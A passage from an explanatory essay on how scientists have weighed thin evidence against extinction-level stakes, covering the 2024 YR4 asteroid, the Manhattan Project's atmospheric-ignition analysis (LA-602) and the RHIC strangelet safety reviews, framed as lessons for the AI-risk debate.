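# Precedents for weighing thin evidence against extreme stakes, and what they offer the debate on AI risk

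## Thin evidence, low probability and extreme stakes

Several times since the 1940s, scientists and governments have had to judge whether some human activity could cause an unprecedented catastrophe. Physicists at the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, asked whether the bomb's heat could ignite the atmosphere. Later scientists asked whether a particle collider could destroy the planet, whether an engineered microbe could escape and spread, whether global warming could run away, and whether smoke from burning cities could darken the sky after a nuclear war. Nobody could settle these questions by trial and error. The evidence was thin, meaning too indirect, too dependent on models or too little tested to fix a probability within even a factor of ten or so, and the stakes were as high as every life on Earth.

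### Expected loss

The usual way to combine stakes and likelihood is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability, which gives the expected loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the use of "risk" to mean expected loss came into risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of American nuclear power plants, and is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines.

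Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the idea to the destruction of the Earth. About 6.5 billion people were alive when they wrote, so a probability p of killing everyone carries an expected loss of 6.5 billion × p deaths. If p is one in a million, the expected loss is 6,500 deaths. A probability that most people would round down to zero can therefore still deserve a serious investigation, although the same probability of a house fire would not.

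Some philosophers and economists think a gamble can be worse than its expected loss, so that a small chance of losing everything is worse than the certain loss of a few thousand lives. Ord and his co-authors don't need to settle this, because on either view the risk is at least as bad as the expected loss. The result depends much more on whether future people are counted. *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a survey of historical cases by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, cites an analysis that estimates that between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>54</sup> people might live in the future. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of between ten million and 10<sup>48</sup> lives. A calculation that can vary by 41 orders of magnitude with one input is not much of a guide, and counting only people now alive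 already gives an expected loss large enough to worry about.

The other input is the probability, and the multiplication is only as good as that.

### Low probabilities and unknown ones

A low probability is different from an unknown one. The chance that a lottery ticket wins the jackpot may be one in many millions, but the organisers know it almost exactly. The chance that a new kind of microbe would spread outside the laboratory might be high or low, and there may be no way to tell which. Similarly, engineers can get a component's failure rate from years of documented use, but for a new type of component they have only expert judgement.

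Decision theorists call a decision "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or only partly known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds "ignorance", where even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, almost nobody knows a probability for certain outside textbook examples with fair dice and coins, so it is better to think of a scale from known to unknown probabilities. Asteroid impacts are close to the known end.

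On 27 December 2024 a survey telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid that seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. To estimate such a chance, astronomers measure the asteroid's position against the background stars and find the many slightly different orbits that fit the measurements about equally well. The impact probability is roughly the share of those orbits on which the asteroid hits the Earth. If it does so on 300 out of 10,000, the probability is 3%.

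By the end of January 2025 the impact probability had passed 1%, and the asteroid was rated level 3 on the ten-point Torino scale of impact hazards. No object had gone above level 2 since Apophis, a much larger asteroid whose impact probability briefly reached almost 3% in 2004. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how observatories around the world divided the work as the object faded, with some overlap so that no result depended on a single telescope. Moonlight stopped observations for about a week in February. After they resumed, the probability rose to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The European Space Agency (ESA), working separately, reached a peak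 estimate of 2.8%. NASA's figure fell to 1.5% a day later and to 0.28% after another night. It was 0.004% by 24 February, when the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its *Final Notification* (2025).

A rise and then a collapse in the estimated chance of impact is the normal course of such an alert, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) explains, and doesn't mean that astronomers changed their minds. If the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a strip a hundred Earths long, with the Earth somewhere inside it, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better measurements halve the strip and the Earth is still inside, the chance doubles to 2%. It keeps rising as the strip shrinks, until a measurement puts the Earth outside the strip and the chance drops almost to zero. The rising figure in January was therefore compatible with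 either a hit or a miss.

There was still a chance of about 4% that the asteroid would hit the Moon instead. It had become too faint for any ground-based telescope to see until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope observed it in February 2026. With those observations, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, cut the uncertainty in the 2032 prediction by a factor of 32. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800, and they found no possible impact on the Earth over the next hundred years. Astronomers knew the asteroid's path better, but it had not changed course, as NASA (2026) stressed.

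A single miss cannot show that the 3% estimate was wrong, since about 97 out of every 100 asteroids with that rating should miss. A better test of the method came when Webb looked for the asteroid after eight months without a sighting and found it half a standard deviation from its predicted position, well within the stated margin of error. The theory of gravity behind the forecast has passed many such tests.

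2024 YR4, at roughly 60 metres across, could have devastated a city or a region, but the stakes were not extreme. The airburst that flattened forest at Tunguska in Siberia in 1908 did damage on a similar scale. For large impacts, Ord and his co-authors cite an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year, far smaller than 3%. Astronomers can defend that estimate because surveys have found most of the big objects and can follow their orbits.

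### Evidence when nobody can run the test

Astronomers could keep observing the asteroid 2024 YR4 until they knew whether it would hit Earth. A physicist who wants to know whether a bomb will ignite the atmosphere has to rely on indirect evidence, because observation can't settle the question before the bomb is detonated. The historical cases use five kinds of indirect evidence, in different combinations.

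Established theory is the firmest kind of evidence. If well-tested physics shows that a reaction must lose energy faster than it produces it, the reaction cannot sustain itself, and no one needs to run the experiment to find out. Theory can therefore rule out a disaster entirely, which hardly any other evidence can do. But it can do so only within the range where experiments have tested it, and researchers at the frontier are trying to leave that range. *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, law professor Johnson's study of how judges should handle such dangers, describes the resulting catch-22, in which a full safety assessment may require knowledge that only the experiment can supply.

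Natural events sometimes provide the evidence that an experiment would. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon throughout its history, many of them with far more energy than any accelerator can reach, and the Moon is still there. Such a natural experiment can count against a danger even when nobody fully understands the mechanism. But somebody has to use theory to show that the natural collision matches the artificial one in every respect that matters. The evidence is also subject to a selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record. Every living observer will find that their own planet has survived so far, however bad the odds were.

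For climate change and nuclear winter, the main tool is the computer model. Modellers can work out what known processes imply under conditions that nobody has seen, such as a stratosphere full of soot. But the results won't reflect any process the modellers left out, so models that share an omission can agree with each other and still be wrong. Ord and his co-authors add that when several imperfect models are available, people who hope for a particular answer tend to reach it, whether they are protesters looking for a threat or advocates looking for reassurance. Models therefore need to be used with care, but these problems don't justify ignoring them. Climate scientists remain unsure of many details, yet the existence, causes and general dangers of man-made warming are beyond reasonable doubt.

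Smaller events of the same kind can be used to check both theory and models. A method that predicts how often huge asteroids arrive should also predict how often small ones do, and people have records of small ones. Engineers rely heavily on learning from smaller accidents. Before air bags became common in cars around 1990, safety engineers tested them in laboratory crashes with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The bags still injured a considerable number of people on the road, mostly lightly, and the engineers studied those accidents and fixed much of the problem. This kind of learning works only if someone survives to study the accidents. It also assumes that a great disaster is a larger version of a small one. A large event may involve a mechanism that never appears at small scale, and where extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they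 grow, a record of ordinary accidents is a poor guide to the worst ones.

Experts know things that no model contains, and on a new question their opinion may be all there is to go on. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but no outcome has corrected experts' opinions about an event that has never happened, such as the end of the world. Johnson also points out that the leading experts on a frontier experiment are usually the people running it, or their friends and colleagues. Even if they are honest, agreement among them carries less weight than the same agreement among outsiders would.

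### Bounds, estimates and the burden of proof

Indirect evidence often gives only an upper bound on a risk, when people want an estimate of the risk itself. Suppose a machine has run 1,000 times without an accident. At the customary 95% confidence level, this record shows that the chance of an accident is below about 0.3% per run, because if the chance were any higher, 1,000 runs would pass without an accident less than one time in twenty. The true chance could be 0.2%, one in a billion or zero. An engineer who knows the machine might estimate one in a million, which is consistent with the bound.

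People mistake bounds for estimates and estimates for bounds. If they treat the 0.3% as an estimate and multiply it by the stakes, they get an expected loss that may be thousands of times too high. If they treat the engineer's one in a million as a bound, they mistake a best guess for a guarantee. A bound on the probability only caps the expected loss. For example, if a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people and its probability is below one in a billion, the expected loss is at most 6.5 deaths and perhaps none. The cap is only as sound as the argument behind it, and the chance that the argument contains a mistake can easily be larger than the bound.

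Which number matters depends on who bears the burden of proof. Critics who must prove danger need good evidence that the probability is appreciable, which a weak upper bound does not provide. If the people proposing the activity must prove safety instead, they need an upper bound low enough for the stakes, and the absence of known accidents is not enough to establish one. When evidence is thin, both sides may be unable to meet the burden, so the choice of who bears it can decide the outcome before anyone looks at the data.

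In science, whoever asserts an effect has to demonstrate it. This rule keeps false claims out of textbooks but also leaves out some true ones. Practical decisions can call for a different balance between these errors. The Stanford entry gives the example of an aeroplane engine that may have a serious defect. Nobody would demand proof of the defect before delaying the flight, since a needless delay is so much less harmful than a crash. Johnson argues that, in science experiments too, being unable to quantify a danger does not mean that people are safe. He also grants that there may be unknown reasons why an experiment is safe, just as there may be unknown dangers.

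The precautionary principle turns this idea into a rule. Under the version governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, which scientists, lawyers and environmentalists drew up at the Wingspread conference in 1998, places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

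Critics call the principle vague and paralysing, and the strong version does seem to forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so will not destroy the world. Ord and his co-authors reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with the disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. This resolves the pencil case but leaves open how plausible a mechanism must be before precaution is due, which was usually the point in dispute in the historical cases.

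The same argument has now arisen over artificial intelligence. Some of the people who build the most advanced systems warn that AI could cause human extinction, and AI Impacts notes that researchers have no agreed method for calculating how likely that is. Physicists, biologists and climate scientists have each found ways to judge a catastrophe they could not test. Which of those ways also work for AI?

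## Whether the first atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Anders Sandberg's essay *Don't Worry* dates the fear that a nuclear reaction might consume the world to the first years of the twentieth century, and describes an attempt at reassurance from 1940. That year, *Scientific American* reported that a chain reaction in uranium had died out in a French experiment because the neutrons moved too fast to split many more atoms. The French physicists warned that this might hold only for their own set-up, but most scientists thought it very likely true in general. They were wrong, because engineers could make a reactor by slowing the neutrons down, or a bomb by choosing a material that fast neutrons do split.

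Two years later, the Manhattan Project faced a question about fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, rather than fission, in which heavy nuclei split. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller in 1941 that a fission explosion could ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In July 1942 Teller met at Berkeley with other theorists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the laboratory at Los Alamos. Emil Konopinski was there too, as was Hans Bethe, who had worked out how the sun fuses hydrogen. Teller asked whether a fission bomb that could ignite deuterium might also ignite the nitrogen that makes up most of the air.

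Bethe rejected the idea almost at once. According to John Lestone, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Bethe went away and came back an hour later with the verdict "rubbish". Bethe said in a 1982 interview that he had not believed it "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Oppenheimer took it more seriously. He travelled by train to see Arthur Compton at a lake in Michigan. Compton ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was a leading authority on how radiation carries energy out of hot matter. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942. *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, by the science writer Philip Ball in Nautilus, puts it in July 1943, but the earlier date fits better because the question had only just come up at Berkeley then.

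### The calculations before the Trinity test

The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test of July 1945. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote the detailed analysis that survives, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602, 1946), at Los Alamos. People usually cite this document to show that the test was safe, but it came after the test, so in that form it cannot have been the reason anyone went ahead.

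Most of what is known about the earlier work comes from later accounts. The fullest is the official history of Los Alamos, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), whose first volume David Hawkins wrote in 1946 and 1947. By his account, the physicists gave the matter "the most careful attention" early in the project and found that nitrogen would be the easiest element in the air or the Earth's crust to ignite. They assumed that only the most energetic of the possible reactions would occur, and as often as theory allowed. Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. At three million electronvolts, or about 35 billion degrees, the reaction fell short of sustaining itself by a factor of 60. That temperature was about 100 times the one at which deuterium was expected to start burning, and it exceeded the temperature of a fission bomb by an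 even larger factor.

In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe also recalled that Teller had put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos, and that "one or two very good papers" had settled it. He may have been thinking of LA-602 itself. Both Bethe and Hawkins gave their accounts after the test, when the answer was known, so neither account shows exactly how strong the argument was that morning. Wiescher and Langanke judge the argument less generously than Hawkins does. They point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and conclude that the physicists could not have called ignition impossible before Trinity. Seidel likewise writes in *The Berkeley summer study* that Bethe had shown in theory that ignition could not happen, but that some worry remained until the test.

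### The energy balance

LA-602 compares the rate at which newly heated air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy. If the loss is always greater, the reaction dies out, however violently it started.

To estimate the energy gained, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller looked for the most dangerous reaction in air and settled on the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei. Oxygen and the other gases are more stable and would release less energy. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the most energetic result that matters is a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The three physicists assumed that every reaction would yield that much, although many would yield less.

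They also needed to know how often the nuclei would react. Physicists express this as a cross section, the target area that one nucleus presents to another, and measure it in barns, a barn being 10<sup>−24</sup> square centimetres. Since there were no measurements for nitrogen on nitrogen, the authors took the geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, which amounts to assuming that any two nuclei that touch will react. The rate at which each nitrogen nucleus gains energy is then

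gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV,

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup>), σ is the cross section, v is the relative speed of two nuclei, and the brackets stand for an average over all the speeds present at a given temperature. The half avoids counting each collision twice. With σ fixed at 2 barns, the gain grows only with the square root of the temperature, and at 10 MeV it comes to about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

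That is the pessimistic version. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged, so they repel each other, and at low temperatures few move fast enough to touch. The rest can fuse only by quantum tunnelling, passing through the barrier of repulsion without the energy to climb over it. In a second calculation that allows for this, the gain at low temperatures is far smaller.

The heated region loses energy through its electrons, which at these temperatures have come loose from their atoms. The fast nuclei gradually share energy with the electrons, and an electron gives off X-rays, called bremsstrahlung or "braking radiation", whenever it swerves past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape without heating the region. This loss keeps the electrons cooler than the nuclei. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates the electrons' temperature by setting the energy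 they receive from the nuclei equal to the energy they radiate.

LA-602 calls the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. It is very large at low temperatures, because the nuclei hardly react. As the air gets hotter, fusion speeds up more than radiation does, and the safety factor falls quickly. It reaches its lowest value, about 1.6, just beyond 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. Because that value is still above 1, air would not ignite at any temperature on these assumptions.

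A factor of 1.6 is a thin margin when the risk is the end of the world, and "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" called the decline "disquieting". But a bomb would have to heat the air to 10 MeV before the margin became that thin. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air before losing its energy, so most of the alpha particles would escape from a smaller fireball and take their energy with them. The bomb would therefore have to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius. According to the paper, this would take the complete fission of about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air, and the paper's estimate was that at most 1% of it would. In the Trinity explosion, equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT, little more than one kilogram underwent fission, so the bomb fell short by a factor of about a hundred million.

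"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" noted that a much larger weapon, one burning deuterium, might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because it would waste less of its energy as radiation inside the bomb. But the paper also argued that in a large enough volume of hot air, X-rays on their way out would collide with fast electrons and carry off extra energy. This effect, inverse Compton scattering, would quench the reaction while the burning region was still small compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

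### Reservations and later measurements

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote that where their knowledge was uncertain they would follow a policy of "exaggerating the dangers", and they mostly did. They checked whether protons could increase the danger, since a bomb might throw up clouds of hydrogen-rich steam over the ocean, and whether the products of one reaction might set off others. In both cases they found that the extra energy would not change the result. They had some measurements for neutrons, which showed that nitrogen's cross section was about an eighth of a barn even at its peaks, far below the 2 barns they had assumed for the main reaction.

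Their conclusion was nevertheless guarded. They thought it "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction would spread, and unlimited spread even less likely. But they saw a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way than the simple advancing front they had analysed. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through its shock and radioactive fallout. Because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable".

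Some of that work could be done safely, because a cross section can be measured with an accelerator instead of a bomb. A new cyclotron at Oak Ridge, the government laboratory in Tennessee, began operating in 1952, the year the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb. Alexander Zucker, a young physicist, used the cyclotron to measure the fusion of nitrogen with nitrogen. For security reasons, his superiors did not tell him directly why they wanted the numbers. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that fusion was less likely than the geometrical estimate had implied. These measurements are better evidence for the argument than the world's survival of Trinity, which is subject to the selection effect.

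Bombs also grew more powerful, and in 1961 the Soviet Union exploded its largest, of 50 megatons. Even that bomb released only about 1/500 of the energy it would take to heat the necessary sphere of air, going by the figures in LA-602 and the official history.

### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. By her account, he had decided to stop the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", she wrote, and the work went on. Compton also told her it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

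Bethe denied there had ever been such a probability. When an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* revived Buck's story in 1975, he replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. In *Nautilus*, Ball also questions Buck's account, because many of the quotations in her article repeat passages from Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

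The physicist Adrian Kent examines the conflict in some detail in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He finds the physical case against ignition convincing, but finds nothing in LA-602 that resembles an estimate of the risk or could be used to derive one. The safety factor is a ratio of two energy rates, and no rule converts a factor of 60 into a one in 60 chance of disaster, three in a million, or any other probability. To get a probability, someone would have had to judge how likely the physics was to be wrong by a factor of 60, and there is no sign that anyone did.

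In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about the puzzle through a colleague, Kurt Gottfried. Bethe replied that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", that it was "far, far too large", and that the analysis did not allow any meaningful statement about probabilities.

But Buck had reported a limit as well as an estimate, and Compton could have set a limit even if he couldn't tell whether the project met it. Kent thinks he probably did set one. Compton never corrected the article, although it portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity and would have been easy to disclaim. He lived for another three years and, as AI Impacts notes, was still giving lectures in the month before his death. If Buck quoted him correctly, about three in a million was the highest risk he thought the war could justify, and he meant the actual risk, not just an upper bound on it. With some 2.3 billion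 people alive in 1945, a risk of that size meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Kent later argued for far stricter limits, and a "Compton constant", named after Compton, has since been proposed for AI.

It seems believable that Compton set a limit, but not that a calculation put the risk just under it, since a real calculation would have been unlikely to land so close to a number he happened to have chosen. Bethe's "simply impossible" is stronger than anything Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were willing to write in 1946, but by the time he used the phrase he had thirty more years of measurements and bomb tests to draw on.

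### Known physics and closed review

The physicists could answer the question because it depended on forces they already understood. Hawkins and colleagues describe the electrical repulsion between nuclei as "among the best understood phenomena of modern physics", and the theory of how fast nuclei react in hot gas came from work on the stars in the 1930s. The theorists could replace unknown quantities, above all the cross section, with values close to the worst possible. The reassuring article of 1940 had relied on an experiment under one set of conditions, whereas LA-602 covered every temperature. The margin was enormous for any bomb they could build, so the answer did not depend on getting the details right. This mattered because weapons physicists did get details wrong, most famously in 1954, when the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with far more force than they had predicted.

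Scientists inside the project also disagreed. Bethe attacked Teller's idea from the start, and Teller, who had raised the alarm, put his name to the analysis that dismissed it. But everyone who could check the work belonged to a programme racing to build the bomb. Nobody outside it reviewed the argument, and a small circle of scientists and officials decided for everyone else. The question was hard to settle even within the government. AI Impacts quotes one of the scientists complaining that the risk had got into a document that went to Washington, where every so often someone noticed it and sent the question back down.

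The public heard conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Before the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll, which included an underwater explosion, critics feared that a bomb might ignite the sea. Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the tests, assured them in a speech that it "will not start a chain-reaction in the water". Wiescher finds that he was right in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, since hydrogen and oxygen nuclei react very rarely and release little energy when they do. LA-602 stayed secret until the 1970s. Nautilus dates its release to 1973, while Wiescher and Langanke date it to 1979.

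## The Brookhaven collider, strangelets and the question of acceptable risk

Nuclear physicists faced a similar question in the 1970s and settled it almost as privately. Theorists had suggested that squeezing nuclei together might produce superdense matter more stable than ordinary matter, and at a 1974 conference someone asked what would happen if it could grow. In January 1978 a committee met for a day and a half at Berkeley, California, and agreed that the local accelerator, the Bevalac, would not make any, partly because cosmic rays had hit the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without harming it. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) reprints the committee's one-page report, which the laboratory director's office had no record of.

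Much more depended on this cosmic-ray argument in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). It was the first collider built for heavy ions (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026, *The many lives of RHIC*). RHIC sent gold nuclei around a ring in opposite directions at 99.995% of the speed of light and smashed them together. Physicists hoped to recreate the hot plasma of quarks and gluons, the constituents of protons and neutrons, that filled the universe just after the Big Bang.

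*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) traces the alarm over RHIC to an attempt to calm a different fear. In March 1999 *Scientific American* described the coming experiments, and some readers wrote in to ask whether RHIC might create a black hole. Frank Wilczek, a theorist who later won a Nobel Prize, answered in the July issue that it could not. He then raised, unprompted, a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would produce strangelets, tiny lumps of a new form of matter. He wrote that one might worry about a transition like "ice-9", the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. Wilczek thought this disaster implausible too, but on 18 July *The Sunday Times* of London ran an article called "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek,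 to review the dangers.

### Black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets

Busza, Jaffe and colleagues (1999) considered three possible disasters in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* and dealt with black holes briefly. To make a black hole, a collision has to pack its energy into a tiny space, and the total energy matters much less. If total energy were what mattered, they note, hitting a fastball would be more dangerous than anything physicists do with an accelerator. Even on generous assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10<sup>22</sup> times too weak to form a black hole. The question came up again with a larger machine, the Large Hadron Collider, after newer theories had made black holes seem easier to produce.

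Vacuum decay would be worse. Some physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its lowest energy state, and that a violent enough collision could tip a small region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Theory suggested that RHIC was far too weak to cause this but could not firmly exclude it, so Busza and colleagues turned to the cosmic-ray argument. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees had estimated how many collisions between cosmic rays had happened close enough for their effects to have reached Earth by now. For iron nuclei colliding at RHIC's energy or above, the updated figure was about 10<sup>47</sup>. RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. If 10<sup>47</sup> natural collisions have not set off a decay, the chance that RHIC's would set one off is at most about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup>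 ÷ 10<sup>47</sup>, or 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup>.

This treats iron as equivalent to gold. Gold and similarly heavy nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are about 10<sup>10</sup> times rarer, and the bound rises to 2 × 10<sup>−26</sup>. The figure for gold is an extrapolation, because nobody had measured how common it is at these energies, but the bound would still be tiny if the extrapolation were wrong by a factor of a million. The selection effect is a more serious problem, because nobody would survive to notice a decay that had reached them. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found a way to correct for it.

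Strangelets were harder to dismiss. Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Quarks of one kind cannot share a state, so those added to a dense lump have to take states of higher energy. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier but can fill low-energy states of its own. A lump with all three kinds, called a strangelet, might therefore have less energy than an ordinary nucleus with the same number of quarks, and so be more stable. Nobody has observed such matter.

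A strangelet could threaten the Earth only if four things were true:

1. Strange matter is stable in bulk, without the enormous pressure inside a neutron star. Searches have found no sign of any.
2. Very small lumps of it last long enough to do harm. Surface effects should make them less stable, as they do with light nuclei.
3. A collision between heavy nuclei can make one. Theory suggests that it is a poor way to do so, and a worse one at RHIC's energy than at lower energies.
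4. The stable form has a negative charge. Theory strongly favours a positive one, because the heavier strange quarks, which are negative, should be slightly outnumbered.

The charge matters because a positive strangelet would repel other nuclei, gather electrons and behave like an odd kind of atom. A negative one would pull in a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that a negative strangelet would sink to the centre of the Earth after growing to 0.3 billionths of a gram. The whole planet might eventually become a ball about 100 metres in radius.

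All four conditions are hard to meet together. Stronger forces between the quarks would make the charge more negative but the matter less stable. In *Intermediate mass strangelets are positively charged* (2000), Jes Madsen found that even if strange matter were negatively charged in bulk, lumps of intermediate size would be positive, so a small strangelet would stop growing long before it became dangerous.

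### The Moon and the supernovae

If RHIC could make dangerous strangelets, cosmic rays should have made them too. Busza and colleagues looked first at the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it. A single surviving strangelet would have converted the Moon into strange matter long ago. If N suitable collisions have happened there, the chance that each produces a dangerous strangelet can't be much above 1/N. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in its ten-year run, so the total risk can't be much above 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> ÷ N.

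The value of N depends on which natural collisions resemble RHIC's closely enough. Busza and colleagues thought strangelets more likely at the lower energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, so they calculated bounds for both energies. They also divided N by a million, because a strangelet made on the Moon would usually be moving fast and would break up before it came to rest. Their revised version of 2000 gives these figures:

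| Collisions that count | Number over the Moon's life | Number after allowing for break-up | Bound on the risk from RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10<sup>28</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup> |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
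| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1 (no bound) |

The figure they trusted most, 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, assumes that iron can stand in for gold, whose nuclei are more than three times as heavy. Kent (2000) points out in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that if strangelets can form only when two gold nuclei collide, the Moon's survival gives no bound, because gold is too rare there.

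Dar and colleagues found a different gap. RHIC's two beams had equal energy and met head-on, so a strangelet made in the middle of the collision could be almost at rest. On the Moon, where the target nucleus is stationary, a strangelet made the same way would fly off at nearly the speed of light and break apart. If strangelets form only in this way, all those made at RHIC might survive even though none made on the Moon would. Most theorists expected strangelets to form among the fast-moving fragments instead, but Dar and colleagues wanted a bound that did not depend on that expectation.

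They found natural colliders in interstellar space, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on with nearly equal energy. Let p be the chance that a collision between two heavy nuclei makes a slow strangelet. Over ten billion years, such encounters would leave about 10<sup>−41</sup> × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from about 10<sup>57</sup> cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain about 10<sup>16</sup> × p strangelets on average. A star containing a strangelet would eventually turn into strange matter and explode much like a supernova. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would therefore have about 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> × p extra explosions a year. If p were 10<sup>−19</sup>, that would be 2.5 every thousand years. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy and could hardly have overlooked that many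 more, so p must be below 10<sup>−19</sup>. RHIC was to make 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> collisions a year, which puts its risk below 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> a year, or 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> over ten years. If strangelets consumed stars and planets very slowly, the bound would be a hundred times weaker.

People can watch a distant star explode and live, so this argument largely avoids the selection effect. But it has gaps too. A strangelet that lasted between a millionth of a second and a million years could start consuming the Earth from inside RHIC, but in space it would decay before a star formed around it. Kent adds that strangelets might become harmless after absorbing hydrogen, which is most of what they would meet in space. The bound also assumes that strangelets survive collisions at up to a tenth of the speed of light, as ordinary nuclei can. The bound varies with the cube of that maximum speed,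 so if the speed were ten times lower, the bound would be a thousand times weaker.

A short lifetime would not affect the lunar argument, since a strangelet on the Moon would have as long to react as one at RHIC. Both arguments fail only if several assumptions hold together, for example that only gold nuclei make strangelets and that strangelets decay within a million years. Busza and colleagues considered these loopholes contrived but conceded in 2000 that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk.

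### Expected deaths and the "comfortable" margin

They had sounded more confident in 1999, even though their lunar bounds were then ten times weaker. The bound for iron collisions at RHIC's energy allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000, which they wrote left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years".

Kent showed that neither conclusion followed. A risk of 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> a year, which the supernova bound permits, would add up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth within 500 million years. In 2015 Kent suggested how the Brookhaven authors might have gone wrong. They had started from a case in which disaster was likely, with RHIC expected to make one dangerous strangelet. Cosmic rays would then have made about 10,000 on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if the risk from RHIC were 1 in 10,000,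 cosmic rays would have made about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore excellent evidence that disaster was not likely, but hardly any evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk.

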